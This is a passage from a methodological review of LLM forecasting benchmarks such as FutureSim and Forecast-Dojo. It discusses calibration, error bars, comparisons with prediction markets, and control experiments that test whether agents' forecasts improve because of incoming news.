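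The size of this error also changes along a trajectory. For 20 forecasts of 95%, luck produces a gap of only about 3.6 points, so an agent that was perfectly calibrated throughout and became more confident as resolution approached would appear to become better calibrated. Using a few bins with equal numbers of forecasts helps, since *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found less bias with such bins than with equal-width bins. Simulating outcomes from the agent's own stated probabilities also shows how large an error a perfectly calibrated agent would get by chance.

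An agent's calibration can get worse when it learns something useful, even if calibration is measured correctly. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. An agent that gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it then reads the news and gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. Its calibration error across all 100 cardinals rises from 0 to about 1 percentage point, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. Its Brier skill score, which reflects the improvement much better, rises from 0.01 to 0.15.

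Calibration is most useful for showing whether an agent's confidence grows faster than its accuracy. For example, an agent that names one answer per question might at first give each answer 40% and be right 35% of the time, then later give each answer 70% and be right 40% of the time. Its accuracy would have risen, but its average skill score would have fallen from 0.12 to 0.07. Goel and colleagues saw unwarranted confidence of this kind when they stopped adding articles to GPT-5.5's archive. The agent kept updating without new evidence, grew more confident and ended with a negative skill score.

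Goel and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of its incorrect final forecasts, which they take as a sign of significant overconfidence. Judging overconfidence also requires knowing how often its forecasts at 50% or more were right, because even a perfectly calibrated agent is wrong on 40% of the forecasts it makes at 60%. GPT-5.5 got about a quarter of the 330 questions right (roughly 82), and 27.4% of its incorrect forecasts is about 68. Even if all 82 correct forecasts were at 50% or more, only about 55% of its forecasts at that level would have been right. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably overconfident, unless most of these forecasts were barely above 50%.

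### How missing forecasts and changing questions distort the curve

FutureSim scores unanswered questions as 0 for both accuracy and skill, so a trajectory can change just because the agent answers more questions. Suppose an agent first answers 100 of the 330 questions and later answers the rest without revising any forecast. Both times, 30% of its answers are right and their average skill score is −0.1. Its overall accuracy still rises from 9% to 30%, while its overall skill score falls from −0.03 to −0.1. This matters mainly for Qwen3.6 Plus, which answered only 36.7% of the questions. One can check for this effect by plotting the share of questions answered, along with a second trajectory for only the questions the agent answered from the start.

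When a model in Forecast-Dojo fails to produce usable probabilities, Ye and colleagues substitute an even spread over the options. This is reasonable, since dropping the failures would leave a model's hardest cases out of its score, but it can make a weak model look better. Without research tools, Nemotron 3 Super had an average Brier score of 0.882, worse than the 0.771 average for even spreads, so replacing the 9% of its outputs that failed probably improved its score.

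A change in how often a model fails to produce a usable forecast can also look like a change in forecasting skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 when it had a notebook, but its share of unusable outputs also fell, from 4.5% to 0.5%. Where it produced usable forecasts in both settings, its score was 0.001 worse with the notebook, which is practically no difference. Similarly, if a model's outputs fail less often on later dates, its scores will improve over time even if its usable forecasts get no better.

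The set of open questions also changes as questions resolve, so average accuracy can fall even when the agent improves. Suppose an agent is 80% accurate on 50 easy questions and 20% accurate on 50 hard ones, for an average of 50%. If the easy questions resolve first and the agent then improves to 30% on the hard ones, its average accuracy on open questions still falls from 50% to 30%.

Goel and colleagues prevent this by keeping each resolved question's last score in all later averages, but the curve then responds less to what the agent does as more questions resolve. By the start of March, 214 of the 330 questions have resolved, so raising the skill score by 0.3 on every remaining question would lift the average by only about 0.1. Few events in Forecast-Dojo have a fourth or fifth forecast date, so Ye and colleagues divide each event's dates into early, middle and late thirds. They compare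 only the 223 of 230 events that have forecasts in all three, and give each event equal weight.

Even on a fixed set of questions, some affect the average score more than others. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance, using a Brier score that runs from 0 to 1. Predicting all the rare-event questions perfectly improves the average by only 0.024 over forecasting 5% for each. Lowering the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15 improves it by 0.05. An agent that spots early signs of rare events may therefore have a flatter curve than one that gets slightly better at forecasting close elections.

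### Error bars for a trajectory

Two kinds of chance affect an average score. The same agent may do better or worse if it runs again, and it might have done better or worse on different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them. With $n$ independent questions and $K$ runs on each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

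where $\text{Var}(x)$ is how much the agent's typical score varies from question to question, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is how much its score on one question varies between runs, averaged over the questions. More runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, four runs halve the variance, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

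The main results for Forecast-Dojo show only the variation between runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy is 57.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across four runs on the same 230 events. The standard error from the choice of events could be as large as 3.3 points, which makes its 1.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol look much less secure.

The 3,188 forecasts behind that average are repeated forecasts of 230 events, so they are also not independent. An agent that misjudges an event on one date will often misjudge it on the next. Treating the forecasts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.9 points. Miller found the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was up to three times the naive one.

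Resampling, also called bootstrapping, is a practical way to account for both kinds of chance. Goel and colleagues draw questions at random from the original set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each question drawn, they pick one of the agent's runs at random and take its score on the given date. They average these scores and repeat the procedure many times. The error band extends one standard deviation of these averages on each side, so the true value should lie outside it about a third of the time.

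This procedure has a weakness in FutureSim, where an agent's notes carry over from one question to the next. If a run adopts a bad rule in January, all its later forecasts may be worse. Picking a new run for each question mixes good and bad runs and hides this shared effect. Picking one run for the whole resample would preserve it, although three runs per model are too few to measure it well. Ye and colleagues resample whole events for their trajectories, which keeps all the forecasts of an event together.

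To judge whether an agent improved, one should calculate the change in score on each question and resample those changes. Comparing the error bands at the start and end is much less sensitive, because it ignores that hard questions tend to be hard on both dates. Suppose the average score has a standard error of 0.03 on each date, and question scores on the two dates have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the change is then 0.019, but treating the two dates as unrelated would give 0.042. A rise of 0.05 would be clear evidence of improvement with the first standard error and weak evidence with the second.

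Resampling questions still treats them as independent, and Paleka and colleagues point out that they often aren't. A single election or war can decide many questions at once, so an agent that guesses right about it will look skilled on all of them. Researchers can resample related questions as a group, but if all the questions come from the first quarter of 2026, this doesn't show how results would vary in other periods. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods, each with its own starting date.

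## Whether accuracy rises as the news arrives

Agents that can search the news usually forecast better when a question is close to resolving than they do early on. In FutureSim, the improvement is clearest in how often an agent's top answer is right. In Forecast-Dojo, the agents' probabilities also improve, but by much less than prediction-market prices do over the same dates.

### Five models in FutureSim

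Goel and colleagues published their trajectories in May 2026. They ran five models three times each, using each model's highest reasoning setting and usual harness. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 ran in Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, and Qwen3.6 Plus ran in OpenCode.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Highest on the first day, rose throughout, ended at 24.8% | Above zero on the first day, rose throughout |
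| Claude Opus 4.6 | Started below GPT-5.5 and rose | Started below zero; unclear how much it rose |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Started low and rose substantially | Started and ended below zero |
| GLM 5.1 | No clear rise | Started and ended below zero |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | No clear rise | Started below zero and fell |

Only GPT-5.5 clearly improved on both measures. It also had the best forecasts on the first day, so its final lead reflects a good start as well as good updating.

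It is less clear whether Opus 4.6 improved. Goel and colleagues write on their web page that it improved significantly, but in the paper they write that only GPT-5.5 significantly improved its skill score in its usual harness. Both statements can be right if the first is about accuracy. They describe only the three open-weight models (DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen) as worse than making no forecast, which suggests that Opus ended with a skill score of about zero or above.

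According to the paper's introduction, all the models used new information to improve their predictions. This is roughly true of their accuracy but much too generous about their probabilities. Even in accuracy, GLM and Qwen gained so little that Goel and colleagues elsewhere credit them with improving only in the modified harness.

The skill score can fall while accuracy rises if confidence grows faster than accuracy. An agent that names a single answer to each question scores zero when its accuracy is half its stated probability. If its stated probability rose from 40% to 60% while its accuracy rose from 21% to 28%, its score would drop from just above zero to just below it.

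Something like this seems to have happened to Qwen3.6 Plus, which became more confident in forecasts it had already made. Its published average understates the problem because Qwen left most questions unanswered, and these count as zero. On the questions it did answer, its final score was almost three times as far below zero as the published average.

DeepSeek's rise is also hard to interpret, because its first forecasts were weak, which left a lot of room for improvement, and it got extra prompts encouraging it to revise. It then changed its forecast on almost every question. Qwen got similar prompts and did not benefit in the same way, while GPT-5.5 and Opus improved without them.

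Most of the models tested (GPT-5.5, Opus and DeepSeek) updated their forecasts, and their top answers improved when they did, though it is fair to criticize the agents for updating too little. Some press coverage has made the results sound worse than this. Mentat's *The forecast that won't update* reports that the models "mostly cling to their first guess", which is wrong about these three. The description better fits a separate experiment in which every agent started from Qwen's weak first forecasts and none raised the skill score to zero. Even there, GPT-5.5, Opus and DeepSeek improved by similar amounts.

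### Twelve models in Forecast-Dojo

Ye and colleagues published their results in September 2026. They tested five proprietary models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6) and seven open-weight ones, including GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their trajectories use the Brier score, where lower is better, so they measure the probabilities directly. The averages over all 12 models are:

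| Forecaster | First third of the event | Last third | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with research tools, no notebook | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.064 |
| Agents with research tools and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.059 |
| Prediction market | 0.597 | 0.438 | 0.159 |

For comparison, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the options scores about 0.77. The models scored roughly the same throughout when they had no access to news.

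All 12 models improved between the first and last thirds when they worked without a notebook. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the models forecast the same events. If a few elections happened to go the way the newspapers expected, every model that read the newspapers would have improved. But it does show that the average improvement doesn't come from only two or three strong models.

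Forecast-Dojo's result looks more favourable than FutureSim's, in which two of the five models made no clear progress. For example, GLM-5 improved in Forecast-Dojo, but the slightly later GLM 5.1 did not clearly improve in FutureSim, where it made fewer updates than any other model. Forecast-Dojo makes improvement easier in at least two ways, by listing the possible answers and by requiring a new forecast on every date.

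On average, the agents in Forecast-Dojo improved almost as much with a notebook containing their previous forecast and reasoning as they did without one. This counts against the explanation that the agents without a notebook improved only because they could not see their earlier forecasts and so could not stick to them.

GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 in both Forecast-Dojo and FutureSim. In Forecast-Dojo without a notebook, GPT-5.5 had a Brier score of 0.564 and an accuracy of 57.7%, against 0.603 and 52.4% for Opus. The agreement between the tests is useful because they cover different months and use different question sources. Their accuracy figures are not comparable, since FutureSim doesn't list possible answers and leaves out easy questions.

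### How far the agents lag behind the market

The agents improved by 0.064, about two-fifths of the market's 0.159. The market was already ahead by 0.073 in the first third, and its lead grew to 0.168 in the last. By then, the average agent was still slightly less accurate than the market had been in the first third.

These averages include some weak models, and the best came much closer to the market. Over all dates, the 12 models without a notebook had an average Brier score of 0.625, which is 0.127 worse than the market's 0.498. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.554 without a notebook, 0.056 worse than the market, and 0.546 with one. No model beat the market on Brier score or accuracy. The market's accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-5.5.

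Ye and colleagues also compare the agents with the market by a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true outcome minus that of the market's probability. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged −0.104 with a notebook. Since $e^{-0.104} \approx 0.90$, it typically gave the true outcome about 0.9 times the probability the market did, such as 54% where the market gave 60%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was about 0.77, or 46% where the market gave 60%.

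Traders had access to more information than the agents, so not all of the gap should be attributed to a failure to learn from the news. The agents could search only an archive of English-language news articles, while traders could also use social media, local reporting in other languages, unpublished polls and whatever they learned from one another's trades. If a leaked poll moves the price on Monday and the first newspaper reports it on Wednesday, an agent that forecasts on Tuesday will look slow even if it has made perfect use of everything it could read.

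Selecting events and dates by their price movements probably also overstates the market's improvement. Favouring events whose price moved towards the true outcome raises the market's average improvement, but it raises the agents' only to the extent that they would have followed the same news.

The test favoured dates with sharp price movements, so the agents often had to forecast on the day traders reacted to something, when the press might not have reported it yet. A test on randomly chosen days would give the press more time and would probably show a smaller gap.

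The restriction to events with good press coverage favours the agents, but most of the differences favour the market, so the two-fifths figure probably understates how well the agents used the news they could read. Measuring that properly would require a reference forecast based on the same articles.

### GPT-5.5 and Polymarket on individual questions

Some of FutureSim's questions also had a market on Polymarket, so Goel and colleagues could compare the agents' forecasts with the market's day by day. The results varied a lot:

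- **Super Bowl:** GPT-5.5 was at times ahead of the market in favouring the eventual winner, although traders had staked heavily on the question, with a total volume of about $700 million. It also led the market on the winner of Portugal's presidential run-off.
- **Nepal's prime minister:** GPT-5.5 moved in the same direction as the market but somewhat later. Goel and colleagues judged its updates reasonable given the evidence it cited, and they attribute the delay to the archive, which lacked social media posts.
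- **Grammys and a UK by-election:** GPT-5.5 did much worse than the market on a Grammy award and on the parliamentary by-election in Gorton and Denton.

Claude Opus 4.6 made forecasts close to GPT-5.5's on these questions but was usually slightly worse.

The Nepal comparison is the most informative about updating because it links changes in the forecast to the agent's stated reasons. The market's smoother line is not evidence that GPT-5.5 updated badly, since a price combines many people's trades, while a single agent's forecast changes only when the agent submits a new one.

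The leads are harder to interpret, because random noise could also produce them. If an agent's probabilities were just the market's plus random noise, it would still give the eventual winner a higher probability than the market did on about half of all questions, and each of these cases would look as though the agent had foreseen the result. Better evidence that GPT-5.5 anticipates the market would be that prices tend to move towards its earlier forecasts across many questions, including those it got wrong.

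Goel and colleagues suggest that traders could use such leads to make large profits. But a trader would first need to know which markets the agent would lead. Someone who followed GPT-5.5 on the Super Bowl would have had equally good reason to follow it on the Grammys and in Gorton and Denton, and it did badly on both.

Their explanation for the bad results is that both questions depend on a group's preferences. This seems doubtful, since the Portuguese run-off also depended on voters' preferences, and GPT-5.5 did well on it. Local knowledge may matter more. International newspapers cover a presidential election closely, but much of the useful information about a by-election in Manchester comes from local campaigners and constituency polls. There are too few markets to test either explanation properly.

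### What is known about newer models

The newest model with a trajectory in the May FutureSim results is GPT-5.5, and the newest in Forecast-Dojo is GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither set of results covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or the models released since.

Second-hand reports of a FutureSim rerun in June 2026 give an accuracy of about 20% for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and about 15% for GPT-5.5. These figures deserve less weight than the published ones. If they are right, the test must have changed, because GPT-5.5 reached 24.8% in May. The rerun probably used new questions. Opus 4.8 has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, and 122 of the original 330 questions resolved that month, so the old set would not have been a fair test of it. The 20% therefore can't be compared with the 24.8% from May. Single accuracy figures also don't show whether the two Claude models learned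 more from the news than GPT-5.5 or made better forecasts at the start.

A near-tie between the two Claude models would fit other evidence. FutureSearch, a company with its own AI forecasting system, compared them on about 1,900 past questions, and their scores differed by 0.0005 (p = 0.85). This test also measured forecasting skill at a single moment, so it does not show how the models update.

Cost helps to explain why so few tests include the newest models. FutureSearch estimates that they cost more than $3 per forecast at maximum effort, or over $6,000 for one run through its questions, so it left them out of its comparison. Forecasting each question on several dates multiplies the cost. In Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $5.85 per forecast without a notebook, or about $18,600 for the 3,188 forecasts in that setting. Researchers who reuse the test may choose a cheaper model.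 *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused the same 230 events in October to test a training method on GLM-4.5-Air, a model released in July 2025.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They gave agents 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, such as whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The agents could search archived news and live web pages, and a separate model screened the web pages for later information. They tested eight models with search, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

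Access to search improved the Brier scores of all eight models. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents with search matched the market, and the best three did slightly better. Without search, every model did worse than the market. Over the full set of questions, even the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than the error from answering 50% every time.

No model in Forecast-Dojo did this well against the market, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to better models. The agents could search more widely, and Wang and colleagues did not select questions according to how the price later moved. With only 54 questions, a small lead could also easily be luck.

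Most importantly, each agent forecast each question only once. In Forecast-Dojo, the agents were closest to the market early on and fell further behind as events unfolded, so an agent that matches the market on 1 July could still be well behind it by 1 August. Wang and colleagues built their test so that researchers can change the date. Asking the same agents the unresolved questions again as of 1 August would show whether the newer models keep up with the market.

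## Checking that the news caused the improvement

An agent's forecasts can become more accurate between January and March even if it learns nothing from the news in between. When it answers again in February, it may find an article from November that it missed on the first day. In FutureSim, it also sees its scores on resolved questions, which may teach it that it has been overconfident. Some questions also get easier as their deadline approaches, since a minister still in office two days before the deadline is unlikely to resign in time.

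Any of these explanations could account for a rising curve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that on the live benchmark Prophet Arena, the Brier scores of both the models and the market generally improved as events approached. The agents in *WorldReasoner* (2026) were right about 62 to 65% of the time early in a question's life and 77 to 80% one day before it resolved. To measure how much of such a rise the news caused, researchers need to compare the agent with a copy that got everything except the news.

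Evaluators also need to run each version several times, because a forecast can improve just because the agent happened to search better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes five runs in which one agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The runs searched for different things, and their probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Only one run identified the main uncertainty, whether the site had updated its static maps. With that much variation, the difference between single forecasts on two dates would have a standard deviation of about 28 points even if no news had appeared. Averaging four runs on each date would halve this.

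### Removing the tools

The simplest control is to take away the agent's access to news. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues gave each model the question, its rules and the forecast date, and asked for a probability in a single call. The later date alone did not improve the forecasts. The average Brier score stayed near 0.769 from the first third of an event to the last, while the same models' scores improved when they had research tools.

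This is less surprising than it sounds, because knowing the date helps mainly on questions with a deadline and is almost no help in predicting who will win a match on a fixed day. Only 40 of the 230 events were yes-or-no questions, so a flat average could hide some improvement on questions with deadlines.

The no-tools runs also leave out old news, and old news can make the date more useful. Suppose an article from March mentions that parliament will vote on a bill on 10 April. If a question about whether the bill will pass is still open on 15 April, an agent that has read the article can infer that the vote probably failed or was postponed, but a model without tools can't.

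Tests that show a model one article at a time also need to control for the date. Yuan and colleagues first asked the model for a forecast as of the day the question appeared, without news. They then gave it a news item and told it that the current date was the item's publication date. The change in the forecast therefore combines the effects of the article and the later date. A third prompt, with the later date but no article, would separate them. If a forecast falls from 40% to 25% with the article and the later date, but to 30% with the later date alone, the article accounts for only 5 of the 15 points.

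Better forecasts with search tools than without them show that access to news helps, but not that newer news helps more. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results that four search services returned every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions, and later replayed them to four models. On the last date before the event, the models had Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244 with these results and 0.258 to 0.300 without them (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). But their scores with the search results changed little as the event approached. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found a similar pattern for football matches. Web access improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512 a day before kickoff, but forecasts made two hours before kickoff were only slightly better than that.

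Researchers should also check whether models use search when they have it, and what they take from the results. In the football test, models searched in only 84.5% of the forecasts where search was available, and one model searched in fewer than half. Their explanations mentioned markets or betting odds 60 percentage points more often when they had web access, so some of the benefit may have come from copying other people's forecasts. Tao and colleagues guarded against this by hiding search results that showed the question's own market price.

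*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent articles sometimes made their forecasts less accurate, for instance because they relied too heavily on rumours or on the latest story. So a model with tools could improve over time and still forecast less accurately than the same model without them.

### Freezing the archive

A stricter control lets the agent keep its tools but adds no new articles to its archive. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through FutureSim with an archive that ended on the first day. The agent could still search the older articles and reconsider its forecasts each day. It finished with 17.9% accuracy (about 59 correct answers), compared with 24.8% (about 82) when new articles arrived.

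This is the best evidence from either replay that news caused an improvement, because both versions had the same calendar and the same opportunity to reconsider. The 6.9-point difference is also fairly large for a test of this size. Its standard error from the choice of questions would be about 3.2 points if the two versions' results were unrelated from question to question, and it is probably smaller because both versions answered the same questions.

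The effect on the probabilities was worse than the effect on accuracy. In this run, GPT-5.5 grew more confident without new evidence and ended with a negative skill score, so frequent updates don't necessarily mean that an agent is responding to new evidence.

Some of this confidence may have been reasonable from the agent's point of view. Agents read in FutureSim's standard prompt that the news database gains articles every day. If the frozen run used the same prompt, the agent could have searched for a resignation in February, found no reports and concluded that the minister was safe. That would be good reasoning if the archive were current. Telling the agent when its archive ends would remove this problem.

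The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of learning from resolved questions. Goel and colleagues describe removing only the new articles, so the agent presumably still saw the correct answers as questions resolved. Some of those answers are also news, since knowing who won a semi-final helps to predict the final. They ran no experiment that hid the answers but kept the articles. Forecast-Dojo partly fills this gap, because its agents never learn how any event turned out and their forecasts still improved.

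Repeating the experiment with other models would be useful. DeepSeek V4 Pro began with weak forecasts and changed nearly all of them, so reconsidering old articles could explain much more of its improvement than of GPT-5.5's.

### Asking again just before the end

The frozen archive shows that GPT-5.5 gained something from the news. To estimate how much more it could have gained, Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately, one day before the question resolved, with all the news up to then and no earlier forecast. It got 31.2% right, which is about 21 more questions than it got right by updating over three months. They see this gap as a clear inefficiency in how the agent adapts.

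Anchoring could explain the gap, since an agent with an earlier forecast of 34% in memory may stay too close to that number. But the agent could also do much more work on each question when it received them one at a time. In that setup, Ye and colleagues found that the same model made an average of 70 research calls for a single forecast. In the full replay, it took only about 11 turns per question over the whole three months.

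In another experiment, Goel and colleagues again asked each question one day before it resolved, but gave GPT-5.5 only the results of a single search for the question's title. Its accuracy was twice as high when it could search fully, with the same date and archive. More searching per question could therefore easily account for the 6.4-point gap. Timing may also have contributed, because the agent in the full replay may have last looked at a question weeks before it resolved.

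Tests that give each question similar attention show little sign of anchoring. In Forecast-Dojo, agents improved about as much with a notebook containing their previous forecast as without one. Tao and colleagues tested this more directly with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model saw either the newest evidence with its previous forecast and notes, or all the evidence so far with no earlier forecast. The average Brier scores were 0.228 and 0.232, respectively, a difference well within the range of chance. If anchoring on earlier forecasts had made the model less accurate, hiding them should have improved its score. However, the prompt warned the model against anchoring, so the problem could be larger without that warning.

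More attention and better timing therefore seem more likely than anchoring to explain most of the gap. One could test this by repeating the final-day experiment and showing the agent its earlier forecast on a random half of the questions. The effort would be the same for both halves, so any difference would come from seeing the forecast.

The fresh forecasts were also no better by skill score, which hardly changed despite the large gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a poor spread of probability over the possible answers. For example, an agent that names one answer per question, gives it 30% each time and is right 24.8% of the time has an average skill score of 0.059. If extra research raises its accuracy to 31.2% and its stated probability to 51%, it scores 0.058. Someone who needs reliable probabilities would have gained very little from asking GPT-5.5 again at the end.

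### Giving every agent the same start

In one experiment, Goel and colleagues used their improved harness and started all five models from Qwen3.6 Plus's weak first forecasts, so every model had the same room to improve. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen barely improved. None of the five reached a skill score of zero, although FutureSim showed them their negative scores as questions resolved.

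When the same models started from their own forecasts in this harness, they finished above zero. An agent that made full use of the news would finish in about the same place from either start. This is good evidence that bad starting forecasts persist, and Goel and colleagues conclude on their project page that agents can stay anchored to them.

However, part of the cause may be the harness's rule that agents should update only after finding specific new evidence. Qwen's forecasts were already poor on the first day, so the agents could have corrected many of them by rereading old articles, which the rule discourages. Goel and colleagues could measure the rule's effect by removing it, or by telling the agents that another model had made the forecasts.

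An agent can also update well and still fail to reach zero, because the average includes questions that have already resolved, and 122 of the 330 resolved in January. If every question starts with a skill score of −0.2 and the agent later raises all but the January questions to 0.1, its final average is still −0.01, even though it has updated well on almost two-thirds of the questions.

On the 46 questions that every model revised, Goel and colleagues found the same ranking of the models, and scores rose very quickly. Agents were evidently able to move away from a bad forecast when they returned to it, which suggests that much of the shortfall on the full set came from questions they never revisited. But the news on those 46 questions was probably unusually clear, so the agents might have done much worse on the other 284 if required to revise them.

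### Relating improvement to the amount of news

If news causes the improvement, forecasts should improve more when more news arrives. Ye and colleagues tested this using the notebooks that agents in Forecast-Dojo carry from one date to the next. Each notebook lists the facts the agent has found, along with each fact's date and the answers that fact supports. For every pair of consecutive forecasts, Ye and colleagues counted the facts dated between the two.

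The estimate of how much new evidence was available to a model is the average number of new facts the other 11 models recorded. Using the model's own count would be circular, because if GPT-5.5 found a crucial article, it would both record more facts and make a better forecast, even if there was no more news than usual. The 567 steps between consecutive forecasts were grouped into four levels of this average, from fewer than about 1.5 new facts in the lowest group to more than about 4 in the highest.

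Agents working without a notebook improved their Brier score by 0.007 per step in the group of dates with the least news and by 0.071 in the group with the most. Without research tools, scores changed little in any group, so the questions had not simply become easier on the dates with more news.

This supports the claim that news drives the improvement. But agents write down what seems important, so the index probably reflects how decisive the news is as well as how much of it there is. The result may largely mean that forecasts improve most when the news is clearest. The index also relies on the dates that agents enter in their notebooks, and it misses any evidence that none of them found.

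Tao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 between the size of models' updates and the number of new pages in their search results. This is compatible with the result from counting facts instead of pages. More than 40% of the pages were new on every later date, but many of them probably repeated old stories, which shouldn't change a forecast.

Agents may also become more accurate because the correct answer starts to appear in the news. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. The mention may not explain the whole difference, since questions whose answers appear in the press beforehand are probably easier anyway. But new mentions could explain some of the rise in accuracy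 in a test like FutureSim, where agents must think of the possible answers themselves. Researchers could check this by separating out the questions whose answers had already appeared in articles by the first day.

#### Do the models that find more evidence improve more?

Ye and colleagues also compared models by their "evidence capture", which is how many new facts a model records relative to the others. If $n_s$ is the model's own count for step $s$ and $A_s$ is the average of the other models' counts, evidence capture is the slope of the best-fitting line through zero:

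$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_s n_s A_s}{\sum_s A_s^2}$$

An evidence capture value of 1 means the model records new facts at the average rate. The 12 models ranged from 0.36 to 1.74. In the runs with a notebook, evidence capture had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how much a model's Brier score improved between its first and last forecasts. The correlation was 0.49 for the number of articles opened and 0.31 for the number of searches made.

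Twelve models are too few to show that agents should take better notes instead of searching more. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.3 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.74, and −0.3 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.31. These intervals are probably too narrow, since four of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. A minor scoring change, ignoring typographic differences between answer labels, reduced the 0.74 to 0.60.

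A more basic problem is that strong models tend to do many things well. They may keep thorough notes and also judge evidence better, in which case making a weak model write down more facts would not improve its forecasts. An experiment could test this by giving the same model notebooks of different quality.

### The smallest credible set of controls

A credible test needs three versions of each run. All three should start with the same first-day forecasts and notes, so that differences in those forecasts cannot affect the comparison.

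| Version | New articles | Earlier forecasts and notes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Kept | – |
| Frozen archive | No | Kept | Normal minus frozen: the benefit of the news |
| Fresh start | Yes | Removed after the first day | Fresh minus normal: the cost or benefit of carrying old forecasts and notes |

Researchers should run each version several times, with the same forecast dates and the same research budget per question. They should hide the results of resolved questions from every version and tell the agent when its archive ends. A run without tools is optional, because the frozen archive already controls for the passage of time and for the agent reconsidering its forecast, but it is a cheap first check. In Forecast-Dojo, a GPT-5.5 forecast cost an average of $0.25 without tools and $5.85 with them.

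Neither FutureSim nor Forecast-Dojo has normal, fresh-start and frozen-archive runs with equal budgets. FutureSim has a frozen-archive run for one model, but its fresh-start run gave each question much more attention than the normal run did. Forecast-Dojo has normal and fresh-start runs with equal budgets for 12 models, but no frozen-archive run. Ye and colleagues could add one by limiting searches on later dates to articles published by the event's first forecast date.

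## Comparing each update with a reference

Average accuracy can show that news helps an agent, but not whether the agent responded correctly to a particular article. To test that, researchers can ask a model for a probability, show it one piece of evidence, and ask again. They can then compare the change with a reference, which is an independent estimate of how far the probability should have moved.

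### Choosing the reference

The final outcome is the least disputable reference, but Yuan and colleagues reject it because it penalises a model for reasonable uncertainty. This objection is weaker over thousands of updates, because luck averages out. Events whose odds the model tripled should turn out to have about three times the odds of events whose odds it left unchanged.

A human crowd's forecast provides a reference for every day, including days when the outcome is still open. Yuan and colleagues use the community forecast on Metaculus and cite its good record, with about half of the observed frequencies falling within the 90% intervals around perfect calibration. For a perfectly calibrated crowd, about 90% would fall within them, so this reference has errors too. The crowd may also react to information the model never saw, a problem that also affects comparisons with market prices over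 a whole trajectory. The best bots now forecast about as well as professionals, so when a model disagrees with the crowd, the crowd may be wrong.

In games of chance, researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer, so they know the size of every error. But the rules fix the strength of the evidence, so these games don't test how well an agent judges that strength, which is much of the difficulty of reading the news.

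### Scoring a single update

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a budget this month. A small party announces its support, and the crowd's forecast rises from 40% to 60%. Three models read the same announcement and raise their forecasts too, so all three get the direction right.

The obvious way to score size is to subtract the crowd's change from the model's and square the result. A better way is to compare the changes in log-odds, which Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, call the weight of evidence:

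$$w = \ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

The crowd's odds went from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25, so its $w$ is 0.81.

| Model | Forecast | Squared error of the change | $w$ | $w$ relative to the crowd's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% to 50% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% to 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| C | 40% to 70% | 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.54 |

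All three have the same squared error, but A under-reacted, C over-reacted, and B responded exactly as strongly as the crowd but from a different starting point. So the squared error alone doesn't show whether a model moves too little or too much.

### EvolveCast: small models against the Metaculus crowd

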